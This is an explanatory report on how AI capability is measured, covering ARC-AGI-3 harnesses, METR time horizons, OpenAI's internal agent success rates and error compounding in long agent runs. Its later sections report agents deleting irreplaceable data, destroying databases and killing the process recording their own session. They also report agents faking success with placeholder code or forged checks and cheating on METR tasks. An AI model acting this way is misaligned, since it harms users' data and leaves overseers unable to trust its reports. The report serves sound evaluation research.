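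Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level. An AI finishes level 1 in 20 actions, level 2 in 40 and level 3 in 25, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.64, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64)/15 = 3.42/15 ≈ 23%.

Another rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%, so that very fast play on easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

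Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can write many pages of reasoning before each move without lowering its score.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release, 0.50% in the April edition of the paper, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model, which ARC Prize had time to test at only one level of reasoning effort. Astra's score of 62.7% followed on 3 September.

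In June, ARC Prize made a small change to the test instructions, inviting models to carry notes forward from one turn to the next, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of the foundation's announcements. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The very low spring scores may therefore be slightly too low, but most of the rise in scores came after the change.

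The better models also played differently. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Researchers had not seen a model do this before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. One of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing.

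### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses on the private games it uses for commercial models. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and compresses the record when it grows too long (compaction).

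OpenAI had explained in July why these features matter. At the time, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record would hold at most 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the record of a level's start before finishing it.

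When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra in September found an even larger difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
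| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning turned off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, its Standard score was lower at low effort than with no reasoning. This may be because a model with private reasoning turned off does its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness can keep.

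ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because every company's model uses the same minimal interface. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. The proper comparison, 7.8% with 62.7%, still shows a very large improvement in eight weeks.

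However, a common interface may favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it may reduce their performance more than that of models trained differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

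### Does the ability belong to the model?

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model, and the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. It helps Astra retain its own conclusions. The two scores are therefore good evidence that Astra can work out the rules, and that much of its trouble with the Standard harness comes from losing track of what it has learned. But deciding what to write down is also part of learning, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should do that without special help.

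Other harnesses contribute more of the solution. Researchers at Duke University developed one using three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on bp35 was 0% with or without it. The model could evidently see the grid and use the controls in tr87, since it needed only the right strategy to win. But people had designed that strategy, so a high score with such a harness partly measures their skill. The foundation therefore keeps these results on a separate leaderboard.

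The boundary between a model and its harness also moves over time. Researchers first got GPT-3 to reason step by step by changing their prompts. OpenAI later built this kind of reasoning into its o1 model, and it now counts as part of the model. Memory features may also be built into models. The 99.9% figure matters more to someone choosing a product, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already retain reasoning and use compaction. The 62.7% figure is more useful for comparing models.

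Several newer models have scored close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result. The newer scores therefore probably come from that harness too and don't continue the series that runs from 0.50% to 62.7%.

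### Whether a high score shows efficient learning

Luck can't explain the results, because the foundation limited random play to one win in 10,000 attempts at a level, apart from some deliberately easy opening levels. Simple recall is also an unlikely explanation, because the test games are private and differ by design from the public ones. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its count includes the actions it took to learn how each game worked.

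Once the leading models of 2026 understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they became able to win. The best entries in a 2025 preview competition had fitted that expectation, since they searched through large numbers of actions for a winning combination.

Astra was efficient in its use of actions, but not of money. Its run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

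Counting actions also leaves out any practice before the test. A developer could have a model invent thousands of similar games, play them, and train on the reasoning that led to wins, with each win as a verifiable reward. The foundation believes something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. The foundation's prompt for testing Gemini 3 Deep Think presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not name the benchmark or specify the colour for each number. The model's reasoning still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses.

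Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't tell whether it had this kind of practice. The same doubt applies to the high scores that Google and Anthropic reached soon afterwards. The result would still have some value if Astra had practised, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games and knew to try every button. But a model that had practised on a million invented games would have needed far more experience than a person to reach the same skill, and no one could tell this from its score.

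Success on one kind of unfamiliar task may also not carry over to another. The small model Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that drop may be due to the harness. Still, treating its ARC-AGI-2 score as a measure of general learning ability would have greatly overestimated its performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accordingly treats the ARC tests as diagnostic tools rather than definitions of reasoning.

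A model can get a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still score low on other benchmarks. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Astra scored 29.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, although the two are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-3. These tasks also require skills that the ARC-AGI-3 games don't test, so the low scores don't prove that Astra is a poor learner.

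OpenAI has drawn a much broader conclusion. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated at 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on this period as the time AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of real life has neither. The games are also short, with a median attempt by a human tester lasting 7.4 minutes, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a job that takes a person all day.

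## METR's time horizon: how long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The longest 50% horizon rose from under four minutes in March 2023 to at least 16 hours in May 2026, when the models were near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. But those tasks are tidier than most real work. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026 that AI can reliably complete research tasks of only a few minutes inside the companies that build it.

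### How METR calculates a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times its testers took while checking the task.

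An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success P on a task that takes a person time t:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = k × log₂(h/t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is 0, so P is 50%.

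On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80%, the odds of success are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39. It takes 3.42 doublings to get from 27 minutes to 289, so

k = 1.39/3.42 ≈ 0.41.

Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. A two-hour task is 1.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its predicted success rate is 63%. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon, so its predicted rate is 43%.

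On this curve, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon a lot. At 99% reliability, the same formula gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is too far below the range where the data are informative to be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

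A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work without supervision, though people often assume the latter. An agent that completes a two-hour task usually needs much less than two hours, partly because it writes code faster and looks fewer things up. Running for days without accomplishing anything would not lengthen an agent's horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault and early mistakes can cause later ones.

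As with the clock readings, an average near 50% can hide consistent failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group.

### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision, and the last two are later estimates.

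| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
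| Claude Mythos Preview | added to the chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The larger set of tasks gives about the same doubling time for the full period, 196 days, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over one year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 if it doubled every 196 days and by a factor of 17 if it doubled every 89 days.

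Reports therefore give different doubling times for what looks like the same trend. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published the day before METR's revision, used seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but that figure fits only the newer models.

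Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The January revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models had not changed. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers them better overall, but had no strict rule for selecting them.

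In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so their January values are somewhat too high. A 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023, and it matters much less than the choice between a seven-month and a three-month doubling time.

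The harness, or testing software, affected METR's results less than it affected Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. METR switched harnesses in January and ran five models on the original tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but all the changes were within the published margins of error. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference.

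### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimated times for the other 26.

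Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. There were too few failures to show clearly where its success rate would drop below half, and a horizon of 10 hours fits such results almost as well as one of 50 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

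*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to think at least part of it was real. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below roughly 15 hours. By early March, METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that number literally either, but she thought it showed her forecast had been much too cautious.

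Cheating made the estimates even less certain. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon, and the effect was large because there were so few long tasks. METR did not consider the figures robust.

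The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks are too easy only by a low standard. He points out that Mythos had plenty of room to improve at 80% success and even more at 95%. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the 80% horizon, which Naam puts at about four hours for Mythos. METR has more tasks of about that length than of longer ones, so it could follow progress at 80% for some time after the 50% figure becomes unreliable.

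Adding harder tasks is slow because skilled people have to complete them so that METR can time them. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of expert work, and if horizons keep doubling, the work needed to time each new task will double too.

### Tests of judgement

METR published a major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

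Two tests used work that a program can't easily mark. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the proposals useful. Usefulness is a practical standard, but its difficulty depends on how often a human expert's proposal would pass. In the other test, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

METR was using a wider range of tests before this update. In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten working days of access to the model. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR chose the tasks to help judge whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

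These tests cover abilities the original horizon misses, but they are less simple. A score for rating arguments has no obvious equivalent in hours, and people have to judge the quality of a new evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the move towards more creative tests and that much more work was needed.

### Clean tasks and messy work

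METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary jobs. Its contractors and the AI agents get the same instructions and begin with little background knowledge. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a working day.

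Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of other differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly. Few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake, whereas an engineer who deletes the wrong customer database may not be able to undo the damage. METR found in its original research that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, their performance also fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too poorly organised for a colleague to use.

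Nathan Witkin also argues that the people whose times set the human baseline were a small and biased sample, and he concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His criticism of the sample undermines the horizon lengths more than the trend. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length, which is possible because METR relies much more on estimates for long tasks.

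METR also found exponential growth in several fields outside its main set of tasks, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The best evidence for other professions comes from a test with more than 1,300 tasks based on experienced professionals' real work. The UK government reports that these tasks took experts seven hours on average, and that the best model's output was as good as or better than the expert's in nearly half of cases. But these tasks were also precisely specified and self-contained, and matching an expert in a comparison is a different standard from passing an automatic test.

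### Success rates inside OpenAI

Data from inside AI companies cover tasks that researchers needed done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight. OpenAI describes the success rates as estimates too, and it was measuring its own product.

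Agents' success rates varied widely with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but 35% of the time at launching a training run and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more of OpenAI's figures, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. The rates span 54 percentage points, much more than the 11-point difference between the two groups of task lengths. Some kinds of work may tend to involve shorter tasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the type of work. Still, a researcher who knew only a task's length would lack a lot of useful information about whether an agent could do it.

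The same report includes OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the models' progress if employees began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the jobs that agents do badly. METR's benchmark has an advantage over workplace records here because its set of tasks is fixed.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the average human time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of almost an hour. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Reliability therefore matters most where mistakes are hard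 to find. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. A separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, and the median answer was 40%.

### Naam's case against the charts

Naam estimates how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, using the OpenAI data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the agents used. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less detail.

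Naam compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on this index, so forecasters can use the index to estimate horizons for newer models that METR hasn't measured. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times longer than the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. These ratios imply benchmark-based estimates of roughly nine and six hours, respectively. The gap is more than a hundredfold for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development.

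Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled contractors. A job that METR would count as five hours could then appear in a company's records as 30 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. Ten is the top of the range, so the remaining gap is probably larger. The benchmark side of the comparison is also extrapolated, not measured on the models that OpenAI and Google used.

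A constant 33-fold gap would shift the long-term forecast by only about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

OpenAI's headline figures show how this can happen while success rates are rising quickly. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are taken as the midpoints of the two task lengths, fitting METR's formula to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October figures give about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to METR's recent rate, but the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double.

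The 80% results are fragile because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, even though the agents would have done slightly worse. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and this one does not.

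Failures unrelated to task length could explain why the two horizons behave so differently. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 had the same ability as in METR's tests, but 15% of its tasks failed whatever their length, because the request was impossible or a tool broke. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it would have to succeed on 0.80/0.85 = 94% of the others. Its 50% horizon would fall from 289 minutes to 157, but its 80% horizon would fall from 27 minutes to about two and a half. If 20% or more of the tasks failed in this way, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

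Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and he reports that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions. But small errors in the adjustment can greatly change an 80% horizon, so the figures of nine and 16 minutes are a poor guide to what the models themselves can do. They may be a better guide to what an employer can expect, since unclear instructions and broken tools are part of most jobs. If so, companies could close some of the remaining gap by writing clearer requests and giving their agents more dependable tools, without needing a more capable model.

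## How errors accumulate in long agent runs

An agent that works alone for hours may take hundreds of steps, and one wrong step can spoil everything built on it. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right and any error ruins the task. The chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

and the chance of getting through 1,000 is about 0.004%. Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, so 100 steps succeed 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, and 1,000 steps succeed 37% of the time. In general, if e is the error rate per step and c is the share of errors the agent repairs, the chance of finishing n steps is

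P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

An agent can therefore handle tasks ten times as long either by making a tenth as many errors or by repairing nine-tenths of the errors it makes. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that one error doesn't make another more likely, but neither assumption holds in real runs.

### Where 2,518 runs went wrong

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs to find the step at which each first went wrong. The agent worked through a computer's command line in 1,851 runs, repaired real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The command-line and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Those two groups used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so the failure rates may be too high for the best agents of late 2026.

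A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision (not just reading a file), was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any route to a solution. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

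The annotators could identify a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake in anything it wrote afterwards. When agents did acknowledge a mistake, it was usually because an error message had appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Recovery rates differed widely between kinds of work. Agents recovered from 72% of first mistakes when repairing software but only 19% in command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. Software usually comes with tests, and a failing test shows the agent that something is wrong and roughly where. Command-line tasks often lack an equivalent. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, and Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery findings as directional because the samples are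 small.

Within each of these two kinds of work, agents that acknowledged the mistake solved the task about as often as agents that didn't, with a gap of at most two percentage points. An agent may see that an installation has failed but not know how to fix it. Another may rewrite faulty code because a test failed, without ever writing that its first attempt was wrong.

Errors also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in command-line work. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as one error causing the next, and many of the later mistakes look like consequences of earlier ones. Invalid commands and other faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while planning and reasoning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. But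 some clustering would occur even if no error caused another, because an agent makes mistakes throughout a very hard task.

A single early mistake doomed the run in a little over half of the failures. In the other 43%, the annotators found no decisive mistake, and the run went wrong gradually. The last step usually didn't reveal the problem, since about 84% of failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that looked correct.

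### Damage in runs that passed

In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, then finished the job and passed the benchmark's test.

Rahman and colleagues searched all the runs for actions like this and found 65 that were unsafe. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. One agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

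Such damage was rare in runs that passed. Of two AI judges that assessed the actions, one found an irreversible, destructive step in 3 successful runs and the other in 14. The study's totals imply about 1,150 successful runs, so the rate was between 0.3% and 1.2%. That would still be alarming for a company that runs thousands of agents a day, and a pass rate doesn't show it. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, because whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the files were for.

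Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder code, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test would expose them.

### Choosing among several attempts

Rahman and colleagues used their labelled runs to train Scout, a small model that judges whether each step of a run is correct. When an agent attempts the same task several times, Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the user keeps the attempt with the highest estimate.

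On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with five attempts at each, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, or seven to eight more tasks. The gain was much smaller on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and a single attempt by another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 76.8%. Scout's training runs came from the same families of benchmarks, which may have helped. On the biological tasks, which Scout had not seen in training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

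The method multiplies the cost and fails unless at least one attempt is good. It also suits only work that an agent can repeat harmlessly, such as writing a program, where a developer can discard the bad versions. A company can't let an agent negotiate with a supplier five times and keep the best result.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

The formula at the start of this section uses steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a version that uses the time a person would need for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

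S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model would fit if a long task were a chain of small subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

The model can be tested against METR's data. Setting S to 0.8 gives t = T × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, close to the predicted 19. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27.

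Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its results on long ones. This could happen if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks, whatever their length, and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds on all of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, for an average of 80%. On 289-minute tasks, it fails almost all of the hard half, so the average is 50%. These averages match METR's two estimates, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. The example is artificial, but GPT-5's results in METR's tests were split in a similar way. Ord had anticipated this effect in his original article.

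By February 2026 he had given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ].

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were all below 1, and most were near 0.6. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord was puzzled that the estimated k for Opus 4.5 was no lower than for other models, and he suspected noise in the limited data.

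A falling failure rate across a whole set of tasks doesn't show how the risk of failure changes within one task. The hard tasks may fail early, leaving the easy ones to make up the long successes. An agent may also become less likely to fail as it proceeds, perhaps because it has finished setting up its tools. Either explanation could account for the pattern in the failed command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues kept for their benchmark, where the median run lasted 24 steps and the median first mistake came around step 7.

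It may be better to think of a long task as a harder task than as a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as an Elo rating measures a chess player's strength, and argues that this fits the data about as well as the chain model. On that view, an agent fails at an eight-hour task because the task demands more skill, and catching slips would help less than the compounding formula implies.

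People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. METR's human testers completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20% of tasks of that length. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes. The figures also combine stronger and weaker testers, which flattens the curve just as combining easy and hard tasks does.

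### Making easy tasks longer

Researchers can separate length from difficulty more directly by extending tasks an agent can already do. Wang, Bai and colleagues did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) with the HORIZON benchmark. For the web and operating-system tests, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a trial run. They then inserted necessary steps, such as a permission check before changing a file, or joined several tasks into one request. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the extended tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

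Across 3,132 runs, the agents succeeded 36.3% of the time. Performance usually held up for the first small extensions and then dropped sharply. The robot tasks, which involved moving coloured cubes, declined most steeply:

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

GPT-5-mini succeeds less often on the longest tasks than compounding alone would predict. If those tasks consisted of four subtasks as easy as the shortest task, it would succeed 0.926⁴ = 74% of the time. But joining subtasks creates new problems. In one failed run, the agent tried to pick up a second cube with a gripper that was still holding the first. The agent also had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it couldn't see and repair errors along the way.

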